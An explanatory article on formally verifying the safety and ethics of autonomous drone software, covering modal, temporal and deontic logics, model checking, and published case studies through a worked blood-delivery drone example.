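# Verifying the ethics and safety of autonomous drones with modal logic

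## A drone's mission as a set of possible states

An autonomous drone is a pilotless aircraft whose software decides where to fly and what to do when something goes wrong. Regulators need evidence about how that software behaves before they let the drone share airspace with people. Formal verification is one source of evidence. Engineers describe the system in a mathematical language, write the required behaviour as a formula (the specification), and have a computer either prove that the description meets the formula or find a case where it does not. Most of these formulas are written in modal logic, a family of logics for words such as "necessarily", "possibly", "always", "ought" and "knows".

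The work on drones started in 2011 and 2012, when Matt Webster, Michael Fisher and colleagues used formal verification to assess whether an unmanned aircraft's software followed the Rules of the Air, the aviation rules on right of way, separation and minimum height that pilots must follow. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues point out that a human pilot will disregard these rules to preserve life, and that society assumes this of pilots. People don't assume this of software, so they tried to build the priority into a drone's program in a form that a computer could check. *Formal Raising* (2026), a paper on ethical checks during the development of AI, briefly describes another drone study, by Ghosh and Smith, who sort a drone's actions into obligatory, permissible and forbidden ones and then verify the result.

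### The decision layer

Dennis and colleagues describe a common design for autonomous vehicles. Continuous controllers keep the aircraft level and on course, while a separate program above them, the decision layer, makes the high-level decisions and uses the controllers to carry them out. The decision layer chooses between distinct options (carry on, turn back, land here), whereas a controller adjusts a motor along a continuous scale. Ordinary aircraft already contain such controllers, and certification authorities are familiar with them. The analysis can therefore concentrate on the decision layer, which is new and makes the choices a pilot would otherwise make.

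*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) further divides the decision layer into rules and principles. Rules, such as the Rules of the Air, govern normal flight. Principles sit above the rules, often ranked by priority, and cover situations that no rule anticipates or in which the system may have good reason to break a rule. Pilots call the judgement needed in such situations "airmanship".

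Many researchers write the decision layer as a BDI agent, a program that chooses plans based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. These terms are names for data. A belief is a stored item of information about the drone or its surroundings, and it may be incomplete or wrong. A desire is a long-term goal, and an intention is a goal that the program is actively pursuing. The programmer also supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. In a drone that carries blood to a hospital, for instance, the new belief "battery low" could trigger a plan whose condition is "a landing site is in range" and whose steps are to request a route to that site and pass it to the controllers. The agent repeatedly reads its sensors, updates its beliefs, picks a plan that fits and executes a step.

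*Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), the report of a workshop of specialists in verification and robotics, mentions behaviour trees and state machines as widely used alternatives to BDI. BDI's advantage is that it records the reasons for a system's actions. Fisher and colleagues illustrate why a regulator might care about those reasons with a car that breaks the speed limit. The car may have a false belief about the limit, or it may have a true one and speed because that looks like the only way to avoid an accident. The two cases look the same from outside, but explicit beliefs and goals let an engineer tell them apart and write a specification that permits one and rules out the other.

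This explicitness also makes the decision layer a good target for proof. Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, contrasts symbolic programs, which consist of statements and rules, with neural networks and other learned components, whose decisions are much harder to inspect. For safety-critical systems, he recommends using symbolic programs for high-level choices and learned components only for jobs such as recognising objects in camera images. A drone built this way still depends on its camera software to detect whether a field is empty.

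### Six states

The blood-delivery drone, which is invented and deliberately simple, can serve as the example throughout. The drone is cruising towards a hospital. It either arrives or runs too low on battery to get there and has to land elsewhere. Three sites are in range: an empty field, a road where it may damage vehicles, and a park with people in it. Dennis and colleagues worked through a harsher version with advice from a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot. Their aircraft runs low on fuel, finds no safe site, and must choose between a field under power lines, a field with people in it, and an empty public road.

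| State | Situation | Facts true there | What can come next |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | Cruising with blood for the hospital | cruising | s1, s5 |
| s1 | In the air, battery too low to reach the hospital | low_battery | s2, s3, s4 |
| s2 | Landed in an empty field | landed | s2 |
| s3 | Landed on a road | landed, property_risk | s3 |
| s4 | Landed in a park with people | landed, person_risk | s4 |
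| s5 | Blood delivered | landed, delivered | s5 |

A state is one complete way things could be at a moment, as far as the model describes them. Wind, altitude and the colour of the drone do not appear in the table, so for this model they do not exist. The table as a whole is a Kripke structure, which takes its name from the logician Saul Kripke. In the form that model checking uses, it has four parts, M = (S, I, R, L):

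- S is the set of states, here {s0, s1, s2, s3, s4, s5}.
- I is the set of initial states, here just {s0}.
- R is the accessibility relation, the set of links between states. Here it contains (s0, s1), (s0, s5), (s1, s2), (s1, s3), (s1, s4), and a link from each of s2, s3, s4 and s5 to itself.
- L is the labelling, which assigns to each state the facts that are true in it.

The last four states have loops because the definition requires every state to have at least one successor. A drone that has landed stays landed, which is represented in the model by a run that repeats the same state forever. Exactly four runs start from s0. One goes straight to s5 and stays there, and the other three pass through s1 and then stay in s2, s3 or s4.

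Formulas are true or false at a state. A plain fact such as landed is true at a state when L lists it there, ¬A ("not A") is true where A is false, and A → B ("if A then B") is true where A is false or B is true. Two further symbols make the logic modal. In the clauses of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modal Logic*, rewritten for states:

- □A ("box A") is true at s when A is true at every state to which R links s.
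- ◇A ("diamond A") is true at s when A is true at some state to which R links s.

Either symbol can be defined using the other, since ◇A means the same as ¬□¬A. A structure satisfies a formula when the formula is true at all of the structure's initial states.

At s1, the formula □landed is true because the drone has landed in each of s2, s3 and s4. The formula ◇person_risk is also true at s1 because a person is at risk in s4, so □¬person_risk is false. At s0, ◇person_risk is false because the links from s0 lead only to s1 and s5, and nobody is at risk in either state. However, ◇◇person_risk is true at s0 because s4 is two links away.

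### One box with several meanings

The clause for the box refers to "every state to which R links s" but doesn't define what a link represents. We have to choose what it represents, and that choice determines what the box means.

With the links in the table the box means "in every next state". To get "always", replace R with a relation that links each state to everything reachable from it in one or more steps. From s0 this wider relation leads to all five other states, and □¬person_risk becomes false at s0, as it should for a mission that can end in the park. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the underlying condition explicit. A relation for "always" must be transitive: if t is later than s, and u is later than t, then u is later than s. Transitive relations make the formula □A → □□A true everywhere, and the one-step relation breaks it. At s0, with one-step links, □¬person_risk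 is true and □□¬person_risk is false. (Engineers normally use a temporal logic, which has separate operators for "next" and "always".)

For "ought", the links run from a state to its morally acceptable alternatives. Suppose the designers of the blood drone decide that, once the battery is low, the empty field is the only acceptable outcome. The relation for "ought" then links s1 only to s2. Nobody is at risk in s2, so □¬person_risk is true at s1, which means that it ought to be the case that nobody is at risk, so person_risk is forbidden. On the one-step reading, ◇person_risk is also true at s1, because the drone can land in the park. Person_risk is therefore both possible and forbidden at s1. This is not a contradiction, because possibility depends on what can come next, while prohibition depends on what is morally acceptable. A logic for ethics must allow both, because ethical rules need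 to forbid things that can happen.

"Ought" also differs from "always" and related terms because something that ought to be true may be false. At s1 the drone ought to have landed, because it has landed in the only ideal alternative, but it is still in the air.

The designers made an ethical judgement when they chose where the ideal links go. If they had thought it acceptable to dent a car to get the aircraft down, they could have added a link from s1 to s3. At s1, property_risk would then no longer be forbidden, but person_risk still would be. The logic can be used to derive what follows from the links, but not to decide which links to include.

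For "knows", the relation links states that the drone cannot tell apart. Suppose the drone lands at dusk and its camera gives the same picture in the field and in the park. In s2 it cannot rule out s4. It knows that it has landed, which is true in both states, but not that nobody is at risk, which is true in s2 and false in s4. What the drone knows is always true, because the relation also links each state to itself. A BDI agent's beliefs can be false, so the relation for belief must not require each state to be linked to itself.

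### Proof and testing

Luckcuck repeats the software engineer Barry Boehm's old distinction between verification and validation. Verification answers "Am I building the product right?" and validation answers "Am I building the right product?" In the example, verification would establish whether the drone's program keeps person_risk false. Validation would establish whether the definition of person_risk captures the risks that people near the flight path care about.

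Testing is the usual way to verify software, and some critics underrate it. Even crude simulations can be useful. Luckcuck cites a study by Sotiropoulos and colleagues in which a low-fidelity simulation reproduced all but one of the 33 bugs that had appeared when a robot was used in the field. But testing covers only the runs that somebody tried. Suppose a flaw in the decision layer sends the blood drone to the park on one flight in 10,000. A series of 1,000 test flights would miss the flaw about nine times in ten.

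Model checking, the main method in the drone studies, automatically searches all of a model's states to decide whether a specification holds. Applied to the six states with the specification that person_risk is never true, it returns the run s0, s1, s4 as a counterexample. It would return this run however rarely it happened, because a Kripke structure records what can happen but not how often. Fisher and colleagues point out that an exhaustive method can show that bad behaviour is absent, which testing and simulation cannot do.

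The counterexample arises because the table lists everywhere the aircraft could land but leaves out the program that chooses among those places. Verifying a decision layer requires including that program in the model. If the program always picks the empty field when the battery runs low, its choice removes the links from s1 to s3 and s4. Only two runs remain, and the specification holds in both, which proves that the program satisfies it in this small model.

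The proof covers only the states in the table, though. Fisher and colleagues note that any such model is an abstraction that leaves things out, so engineers should check their results against the actual environment. They add that, apart from a small class of systems, exhaustive search is not yet possible for systems of realistic industrial size, which pushes engineers towards coarser models. The workshop report by Farrell and colleagues describes a team that verified software for a robotic arm meant to grasp space debris, using both proofs and checks during operation. The team found that requirements that looked satisfied in simulation ran into the limits of the physical hardware. In the blood example, the model has no state in which someone is asleep in the long grass of the field, so an exhaustive search would not find that case.

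### Safety constraints and ethical constraints

Dennis and colleagues sort the requirements on an autonomous system into technical, legal and ethical ones. A technical requirement might be that an aircraft can fly at 10,000 feet, and a legal one that a car carries visible registration markings. Their example of an ethical requirement is that an unmanned aircraft never chooses to do something dangerous "unless it has no other option".

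A typical safety constraint is a required separation distance. Farrell and colleagues describe a simulated warehouse in which software checked, while the system ran, that a robot hanging from a gantry kept its distance from a human worker. This check only has to measure the gap at each moment, regardless of what else the robot could have done. An ethical constraint of the kind that Dennis and colleagues have in mind also depends on the alternatives. Whether a landing on the road was acceptable depends on whether the field was in range, so a check has to look at the links that the drone did not take as well as the one it took. It also needs a ranking of harms. Fisher and colleagues imagine a drone that is about to crash into either a pile of rubbish or the car parked beside it. The ranking there could be as simple as comparing repair bills, with harm to a human counted as worse than any outcome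 that harms nobody.

Dennis and colleagues limit their ethical concerns to harm or damage to people, animals, the aircraft itself and property. Luckcuck discusses a British standard on the ethical design of robots, BS 8611, that defines ethical harm more broadly, as anything likely to compromise psychological, societal or environmental well-being. That would include a camera drone that makes people uneasy in their gardens.

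The line between the two sorts of constraint is also less firm than the warehouse example suggests. A geofence is a virtual boundary that a drone must not cross. Obeying it can endanger people, even though the rule looks like a pure safety constraint that can be checked from position alone. Fisher and colleagues consider a failing drone that can reach an unpopulated area only by crossing the geofence around it. They argue that the drone should tell air traffic control that it will breach the fence and then do so, because otherwise it would crash where people are. If such a fence surrounds the empty field in the blood example and the road is out of range, a program that provably never crosses the fence will also provably land in the park whenever the battery runs low. The safety rule existed to protect people, and whether to keep it here is an ethical question about whom to put at risk.

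A computer can check either sort of constraint once someone has written it as a formula and drawn the links it depends on. If an engineer proves that the formula holds in a model like this one, with six states and a few labels, what can they conclude about a real drone?

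## Safety rules over time and how a model checker tests them

A flight rule usually has to hold from take-off to landing, so engineers write it in a temporal logic, whose operators range over whole flights. The model checker's result depends on this formula, on how the checker searches, and on what the engineers left out of the model.

### Rules about a single run

Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes one run at a time, where a run is an endless sequence of states, each linked to the next. If p and q are formulas, then at any point on a run:

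- X p ("next p") is true when p is true at the following state.
- F p ("eventually p") is true when p is true now or at some later state.
- G p ("always p") is true when p is true now and at every later state.
- p U q ("p until q") is true when q is true now or later, and p is true at every state before that.

Humphrey and Muñoz, in *Preliminary Application of Formal Verification to an Autonomy Architecture for Unmanned Aircraft* (2024), take only X and U as basic and define F p as "true U p" and G p as ¬F¬p. The definition of G works because p is always true exactly when ¬p is never true. Most of the drone papers write □ for G and ◇ for F, but the letters avoid confusion with the one-step symbols. A model satisfies an LTL formula when every run from its initial states satisfies it.

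For the blood drone, an engineer might write G(low_battery → F landed), which means that whenever the battery is too low to reach the hospital, the drone eventually lands. The formula holds because in every run where the battery runs low, the drone lands one step later.

Real flight rules can be written as short formulas. In *Formal Methods for the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), Webster, Fisher and colleagues took the rule that two aircraft meeting head-on must each turn right and wrote it as G(objectIsApproaching → direction = Right).

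### Rules about what remains possible

Some rules are about the options a drone has during a run, which the run itself doesn't show. Branching-time logics can express these rules. In the best known, computation tree logic (CTL), a formula is true or false at a state, and every temporal operator has a prefix: A for "on every run from here" or E for "on some run from here". EF person_risk is true at s0 because some run from s0 reaches the park. AF person_risk is false there because other runs never reach it.

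A useful CTL rule for a drone is AG EF landed, which requires that the drone have some way to land from every state it can reach. No LTL formula expresses this. The rule holds in the six-state model, but it would fail if we added a reachable state in which the drone is over open sea with no landing site in range and no way back.

### The search by hand

We can follow by hand the search that produced the earlier counterexample. In CTL, the specification that person_risk never happens is AG ¬person_risk. It fails at exactly those states where EF person_risk is true, so the model checker computes these states by working backwards from the ones where person_risk is true.

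The checker starts with s4, the only state where person_risk is true. It then adds every state that links to a state in the set. The only other state that links to s4 is s1, so the set becomes {s1, s4}. In the next round, s0 joins because it links to s1. The remaining states, s2, s3 and s5, link only to themselves, so the set stops growing at {s0, s1, s4}. The specification fails because this set contains the initial state, s0. To produce the counterexample, the checker follows the links forwards from s0 and returns the path s0, s1, s4.

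The search always ends because the model has finitely many states and each round either adds a state or stops. For a nested formula such as AG EF landed, the checker first labels the states where EF landed is true. It then treats that label as an ordinary fact when it evaluates the outer AG. The running time is proportional to the size of the model times the length of the formula.

LTL checkers usually turn the negation of the formula into an automaton that accepts exactly the runs that break the rule. They then search the model and the automaton together for a run of the model that the automaton accepts. The automaton can grow exponentially with the length of the formula.

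### Bad things, good things and wind

AG ¬person_risk is a safety property, which requires that something bad never happens. A finite run can refute it, because nothing the drone does after landing in the park can undo the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it, because the good thing might still happen later. A counterexample must therefore be infinite, and the checker reports it as a path into a loop.

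The property AF(landed ∨ delivered) means that the drone eventually lands or delivers on every run. To test it, the checker starts with the set of states where the drone has already landed or delivered, which are s2, s3, s4 and s5. Because the property covers every run, the checker adds a state only when all of that state's successors are in the set. It adds s1, whose three successors are all in the set, and then s0, whose successors are s1 and s5, so the property holds.

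Now suppose that a strong wind can hold the drone in s1, which we represent with a link from s1 to itself. Because s1 is now one of its own successors and is not in the set, the checker never adds it, and so never adds s0 either. The property fails, and the counterexample is the path s0, s1, s1, s1 and so on forever.

A fairness assumption excludes unrealistic runs from the search, such as those in which the wind never drops. In LTL we can build it into the formula: GF ¬low_battery → F(landed ∨ delivered). GF p means that p is true infinitely often. Since low_battery is true only at s1, the condition fails on the run that stays in s1 forever and holds on all the others, and the whole formula is true. CTL cannot express this condition inside a formula, so CTL checkers accept it as a separate input and apply A and E only to the fair runs.

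However, this fairness assumption allows the wind to drop after an hour, when the battery may last only four minutes. A real drone would eventually crash rather than stay in s1 forever, but the model has no crash state. A better model would include one and count down the remaining charge. "The drone never crashes" is a safety property that needs no fairness assumption.

A rule with a deadline, such as "the drone lands within four minutes", is also a safety property, because a finite run can refute it. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (Rastgoftar, 2026) uses such deadlines for teams of drones that take turns watching an area. One rule requires each moving drone to reach the space between its three assigned neighbours before the current phase of the operation ends.

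### Checking a pilot's rules

The 2011 study by Webster and colleagues covered three of the British Rules of the Air: the head-on rule, the rule that an aircraft near an aerodrome makes all its turns to the left unless told otherwise, and the rule that no aircraft taxis without permission. They avoided rules that have ambiguous wording or give specific heights and distances. They liked the two turning rules because these can conflict, as when a drone near an aerodrome meets another aircraft head-on. Their formula for the left-turn rule resolves the conflict by exempting a drone when an object is approaching it.

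The program under test, called the Executive, receives messages from a sensor unit, a navigation manager and air traffic control. It was first modelled for Spin, a widely used LTL model checker. In this model, the sensor unit and the navigation manager send alerts at arbitrary moments, so the search covers every order in which alerts can arrive. All three formulas held.

The model contains no positions, flight controls or airframe. Webster and colleagues argue that leaving these out does not reduce the model's accuracy, because they wanted to check the Executive's decisions against the information it has. That is fair, but the omission limits the conclusion. Spin proved that the Executive sets a variable called direction to Right, but not that the aircraft would then miss the other one.

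They also wrote the Executive as a BDI agent with 44 plans and checked it with Agent JPF, a model checker that runs the agent program itself instead of a separate description of it. The formulas now referred to beliefs. For example, whenever the Executive believes that an object is approaching, it also believes that its direction is to the right. This version also satisfied the three rules.

Webster and colleagues then made the agent more like a good pilot by adding plans that take the other aircraft's apparent intention into account. If an oncoming aircraft drops its left wing, it is probably about to turn left, and the agent would make a collision more likely by turning right. The improved agent sometimes turns left, which breaks the head-on rule as originally written, so Agent JPF would have reported the safer program as faulty. They replaced the original formula with three, covering oncoming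 aircraft that intend to turn right, those that intend to turn left and those whose intention is unknown. The agent satisfied all three.

Webster, Cameron and colleagues, in *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Using Model Checking and Simulation* (2014), extended the list to 23 requirements. Eight came from the Rules of the Air and 15 from interviews with experts about airmanship. Examples of the latter are that the Executive checks the fuel before taxiing, that it diverts when airspace closes, and that it never stops consulting air traffic control. This last one has the form GF p, where p is the belief that the Executive has just polled the air traffic control system. (Webster and colleagues reserve the word "liveness" for formulas of this form and call a plain F p "reachability".)

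Three separate rules about collisions became the same formula: whenever the Executive believes that there is an intruder aircraft, it eventually believes that it is in the "emergency avoid" phase of flight. "Eventually" sets no time limit, so a program that waited a thousand steps before it began to turn would also satisfy the formula. Webster and colleagues acknowledge that some rules may need explicit limits, such as "within 5 seconds", and suggest real-time model checkers for them.

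The formula also matches the rules only under the assumptions they list: the sensors report every intruder accurately, the route planner always returns a route that avoids other aircraft, and the flight controls follow that route. Webster, Fisher and colleagues relax the first assumption in *Model Checking and the Certification of Autonomous Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2011), a companion technical report to the earlier study, by using a sensor that misses 5 per cent of head-on aircraft.

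### Distances and margins

Many rules involve quantities such as distance. LTL can represent a distance only as a true-or-false statement, such as "the drone is too close", which leaves out how close it is. Signal temporal logic (STL) works directly with measured signals and puts time intervals on its operators. The STL formula G[0,20](distance ≥ 50) requires the drone to stay at least 50 metres from people for the next 20 seconds.

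An STL formula also has a robustness value, which measures by how much a flight satisfies or violates it. For "distance ≥ 50", the value at a given moment is the distance minus 50. "Always" takes the smallest value in its interval, "eventually" takes the largest, and "not" reverses the sign. The flight satisfies the formula if the result is positive and violates it if the result is negative.

Suppose the drone must stay at least 50 metres from people. It measures its distance from the nearest person every ten seconds and gets 80, 62 and 55 metres. These exceed the minimum by 30, 12 and 5 metres, so the drone kept the rule with 5 metres to spare. If each measurement is wrong by less than 5 metres, the drone still kept the rule at those three moments.

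We can't say the same about the time between readings. If the drone can approach or retreat at up to 3 metres per second, it could have come within 43.5 metres of someone between the second and third readings and moved away again. More frequent readings would reduce this uncertainty. With a reading every two seconds, a drone that is 55 metres away at two successive readings cannot have been closer than 52 metres in between. The margin also describes only one flight. Designers can also use robustness to construct controllers, and Rastgoftar cites work on robot teams that does this with a differentiable version of it.

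The 2014 study shows why margins matter even when the specification is a plain yes-or-no formula. One of the Rules of the Air forbids flying within 500 feet of any person, vessel, vehicle or structure. To check this rule against another aircraft, Webster and colleagues needed a model that included distances, so they gave the drone and a single oncoming aircraft headings, speeds, positions and fixed altitudes. They then checked that the Executive never believes the separation is unsafe, a belief the program adds exactly when the distance falls below 500 feet. Agent JPF tried about a thousand sensor ranges, from 16,700 to 20,000 feet in one-metre steps, and the rule held each time.

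Webster and colleagues compared this model with a detailed flight simulator. At the longest sensor range, the two aircraft passed 1,129 feet apart in the model but only 820 feet apart in the simulator. The drone in the model changed heading instantly, while the simulated drone turned gradually. After they added the simulator's turn rate of 0.83 degrees per second to the model, the distance fell to 929 feet. They ran the model checker again, and the rule still held.

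The first model put the drone 629 feet clear of the limit, while the simulator put it 320 feet clear. This 309-foot error did no harm because the simulated margin was large. If the simulated aircraft had passed at 450 feet, the same error would have led to a proof that the drone keeps a rule it breaks in the simulator. Even the corrected model overstated the separation by 109 feet.

Adding detail to a model can reduce what the search covers. Webster and colleagues give the example of a sensor that reports either "intruder" or "no intruder". With a simple model, the search tries both values and so covers every response that the Executive can make to that sensor. A model with realistic positions may never put an intruder in range, so the search would skip the avoidance code. They recommend using several models with different levels of detail.

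### Faults that tests missed

Model checkers are at least as useful for finding errors as for proving there are none. In 2011, Webster and colleagues planted an error in the BDI agent to see whether Agent JPF would find it. They removed the priority of collision avoidance over navigation, so that near an aerodrome the drone would start turning right to avoid an aircraft and then turn left to follow its route. Agent JPF found the error when they checked the head-on rule.

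In their 2014 study, Webster and colleagues found an error that they had not inserted deliberately. They required the Executive to eventually delete every belief it forms about its fuel level, because keeping an old belief alongside a new one could lead it to approve a route for which it has too little fuel. After almost six minutes, Agent JPF reported a violation. The program updated its fuel level at three points in the flight but deleted the old value at only two. They added the missing deletion and reran the check, which took two hours and found no error. Their simulated flights had not revealed the fault because the virtual aircraft always carried enough fuel.

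Humphrey and Muñoz investigated the cause of a known fault in ICAROUS, NASA's prototype software for autonomous drones, which combines separate modules for jobs such as avoiding traffic and respecting geofences. A module called Cognition decides which behaviour is in charge at each phase of flight. The behaviour that starts the planned route after take-off did not switch on when it should have, so the developers had added code to start it manually.

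They modelled Cognition, together with the module that follows the route and the simulation framework that runs both. The flight plan had a fixed length of six. The drone took between one and three time steps to reach each waypoint, and Spin tried every possibility. In the first version of the model, simulated flights never ended. They checked the formula F(missionStart = FLIGHT), which requires the mission to eventually enter its flight phase, and Spin returned a loop in which it never does. The statement that should have set missionStart was missing.

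With that statement in place, the route behaviour switched on but restarted repeatedly, which violated a formula requiring the software to set the flight plan exactly once. Fixing this exposed another fault. When the landing behaviour took over, the software marked the route behaviour as finished without running its closing steps. The fourth version of the model satisfied the formulas for all three problems. Humphrey and Muñoz used five more formulas to build confidence in it, including one stating that the drone does not reach waypoint 5 before waypoint 4.

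They then copied the changes into an experimental version of the real code and removed the manual start. This version passed 43 of the 44 integration tests. The failed test checks interactions with the Traffic Monitor, which predicts when other aircraft will come too close. The model left out this module, as well as geofences, other traffic and the drone's exact position.

Another limitation, which Humphrey and Muñoz acknowledge, is that their model runs as a single process, like the simulation version of ICAROUS. On board a drone, the modules run in parallel and exchange messages, and the order in which they act can vary between flights. Some orders occasionally make the integration tests fail. Spin is designed for this kind of problem, but in 2024 they left this analysis for future work.

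### State explosion

All of these models are small because of state explosion, the rapid growth in the number of states as drones are added. If one drone has 1,000 states, a model of three drones can have up to 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000, or a billion, though the true number may be lower because some combinations never occur. To check every combination, a checker that handles a million states per second would need about 17 minutes for three drones, 12 days for four and 32 years for five.

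A check can be slow even when it reaches few states. The two-hour fuel check reached just 365 new states, but Agent JPF runs the actual program, so it had to execute about 1.7 billion Java instructions. In 2011 Spin needed milliseconds to check a rule on its simpler model, whereas Agent JPF needed minutes or hours. Long formulas are also hard to check. Humphrey and Muñoz wanted to check that the drone reaches all its waypoints in order, but Spin could not complete the search even with much more memory, so they settled for formulas about the last two waypoints.

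The most direct remedy is abstraction, which merges states whose differences are irrelevant to the specification. If a rule depends only on whether the battery is low, the model doesn't need a separate state for each percentage of charge. Webster and colleagues cite work by Clarke, Grumberg and Long, who used abstraction to check a program with more than 10^1300 states. An abstraction that merges too many states can produce false alarms, which are counterexamples that the real program could never follow. Engineers then have to refine the abstraction.

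Other remedies avoid redundant work. Partial-order reduction lets the checker explore only one order of steps when two drones take steps that don't affect each other. Symmetry reduction lets it treat up to six joint states as one when three drones run the same program, because swapping the drones doesn't affect the result of the check. Engineers can also verify each drone separately, under stated assumptions about how the others behave, provided they then verify those assumptions. Symbolic model checking stores sets of states as formulas instead of listing them, so "battery below 20 per cent" represents every state in which that is true.

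### One query for many environments

Bounded model checking uses the symbolic approach but limits the length of a run. The engineer chooses a number of steps, K, and writes a formula that is true of a run exactly when the run starts in an initial state, follows the links for K steps and breaks the specification within those steps. A solver then looks for values that make the formula true.

For the blood drone with K = 1, the formula requires a state x₁ such that s0 links to x₁ and person_risk is true at s0 or x₁. No such state exists, so the solver returns "unsatisfiable". With K = 2, the solver finds x₁ = s1 and x₂ = s4, which is the familiar counterexample. The K = 1 result was correct but covered only the first step of the flight. An "unsatisfiable" result therefore rules out violations only in runs of at most K steps, unless the engineer can also show that longer runs add nothing new.

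An SMT ("satisfiability modulo theories") solver can search for values that satisfy formulas mixing logic with arithmetic, so we can also leave parts of the environment unspecified. For example, we could make the location of people on the ground a variable and check whether any combination of location and run leads to harm. If the drone's program always lands in the field when the battery runs low, the solver would return a run that ends in the field with a person standing there.

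Ain, Kole and colleagues, in *Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026), from research groups in Bremen and Islamabad, use this approach to test a fixed flight policy. Their drone moves through a three-dimensional grid, at most one cell along each axis per step. It heads for its destination, climbs when an obstacle is in the way and sidesteps no-fly zones. The positions and sizes of the obstacles and zones are variables, which they write together as θ. The solver Z3 receives this question:

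Is there an environment θ in which the policy produces a run of states X₀, …, X_K that breaks the requirements?

The drone must stay clear of obstacles and no-fly zones, keep below the altitude limit, never exhaust its battery, and land at its destination within K steps without entering a failure state. The step limit turns the liveness requirement "it eventually arrives" into one that a finite run can refute. If K were too small for the trip, every environment would give a counterexample. Z3 returns the environment and the flight for any counterexample it finds. If it finds none, the policy meets the requirements in every environment within the stated ranges. For a single obstacle and a single no-fly zone, the published ranges for their "safe" region allow about 224 million arrangements, too many to simulate one at a time.

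Ain and colleagues varied the grid from 25 to 125 cells per side, with one to four obstacles and one to four no-fly zones. On the 100-cell grid, all 3,643 queries in the safe region were unsatisfiable, and all 3,526 in the "risky" region produced a counterexample. For one of these, Z3 took 0.41 seconds to find a counterexample with a no-fly zone across the start of the drone's route. The slowest query reported for the largest grid took about 16 seconds. The published totals omit the risky region for the two smallest grids. For the safe region of the largest grid, they list 2,285 queries but 2,286 results, made up of 2,285 unsatisfiable results and one timeout.

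These results are good evidence that the method is fast, but they provide little evidence about whether the policy is good. Ain and colleagues defined the safe region by placing obstacles away from the drone's normal route and the risky region by placing them on or near it, which largely settled the answers in advance. In their worked example of a safe case, the drone never goes beyond y = 28 and every obstacle starts at y = 38 or more. The published safe ranges also begin at x = 40, which is outside the smallest grid. Unless they rescaled the ranges for that grid, which they don't mention, its 39,050 unsatisfiable results would mean only that no permitted environment exists there. A harder test would put obstacles at the edge of the route, where the result isn't obvious in advance.

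The model also leaves out speed, vehicle dynamics and moving obstacles. It checks safety only at the grid points and not along the path between them, much as STL leaves the time between two readings unchecked. Because the policy takes θ as an input, the drone in the model always knows exactly where every obstacle is. The query therefore covers every possible obstacle position but no case in which the drone fails to detect an obstacle.

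## Obligation, permission and prohibition in logic

Once a drone has landed in the park, it has broken the rule G ¬person_risk, and the rule no longer constrains what it does next. A second rule, G(person_risk → F alert), would require a drone that endangers someone to eventually raise an alert. It adds nothing to the first rule, which already excludes every run that would trigger it. In deontic logic, the modal logic of obligation, an obligation can remain true while the drone violates it, and the violation can bring other obligations into force.

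### Ideal states

Standard deontic logic (SDL) adds one operator, O, to propositional logic. Op means "it ought to be that p", and it is true at a state when p is true at every ideal alternative to that state. This is the same clause as for the box, with the links read as "is ideal". Pp ("p is permitted") is defined as ¬O¬p, so it is true when p is true at one or more of the ideal alternatives. A prohibition is an obligation that something be false, O¬p. (Deontic logicians usually write Fp for this, but F already stands for "eventually" here.) Ghosh and Smith's three labels for a drone's actions follow this division into obligation, permission and prohibition.

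If the designers count both the field and the road as ideal alternatives to s1, P(property_risk) and P(¬property_risk) are both true at s1. Denting a car is then optional, meaning the drone breaks no rule whether it dents one or not.

*From Ideal Worlds to Ideality* gives a standard list of axioms and rules. SDL keeps all of propositional logic and adds three principles:

- K: O(p → q) → (Op → Oq). If a conditional is obligatory and its first part is obligatory, then so is its second part.
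- D: Op → Pp. Whatever is obligatory is permitted.
- Necessitation: if p is a theorem, then so is Op.

If we write out the definition of P, axiom D becomes ¬(Op ∧ O¬p), which rules out conflicting obligations. The axiom holds when every state has at least one ideal alternative.

The main difference between "ought" and "always" is that SDL has no axiom Op → p, whereas Gp → p is true at every point of every run. The formula Op ∧ ¬p, which describes a violation, is consistent. It is true at s1, for example, when p stands for "landed".

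### Obligations about whole flights

A drone needs obligations that refer to the future, so O has to work alongside the temporal operators. Priya and Rao (2025), in *Deontic Temporal Logic for Formal Verification of AI Ethics*, a paper they revised in March 2026, do this by treating each world as a whole history, with a separate set of ideal links for each moment. They evaluate a formula at a time t in a history w:

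- Gp is true when p is true in w at t and at every later time.
- Op is true when p is true at time t in every history that the links for time t count as ideal for w.

G therefore moves along one history, while O compares histories at one moment. This makes the order of the two operators important. Suppose the field has flooded, which leaves the blood drone three possible histories:

| History | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 onwards |
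|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | s0, cruising | s5, delivered | s5 |
| Road | s0, cruising | s1, battery low | s3, property at risk |
| Park | s0, cruising | s1, battery low | s4, person at risk |

At time 0, the designers count only Delivery as ideal, whichever history the drone is in. From time 1, a drone in Road or Park can no longer deliver, and the designers count Road as ideal for both histories.

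In the Road history at time 0, OG ¬property_risk ("it ought to be that property is never at risk") is true, because the only ideal history at that moment is Delivery, which never puts property at risk. GO ¬property_risk ("it is always the case that property ought not to be at risk") is false, because at time 2 the ideal history is Road, where property is at risk. The first formula concerns whole flights as judged at take-off, while the second requires the obligation to hold at every moment.

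GO ¬property_risk can also be true when OG ¬property_risk is false. Suppose the designers accept both Delivery and Road at take-off, but the police close the road to drones at time 1, after which only Delivery is ideal. In the Delivery history, GO ¬property_risk is true at time 0, because at each moment no damage occurs in the histories that are ideal at that moment. OG ¬property_risk is false, because a flight that ends on the road was acceptable at take-off.

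Priya and Rao require every history to have at least one ideal alternative at each time, but they don't require that alternative to still be achievable, so designers have to add that restriction themselves. If the designers left Delivery as the only ideal alternative after the battery ran low, both formulas would be true in Road. The drone would then have an obligation it could not meet and no guidance on whether to choose the road or the park.

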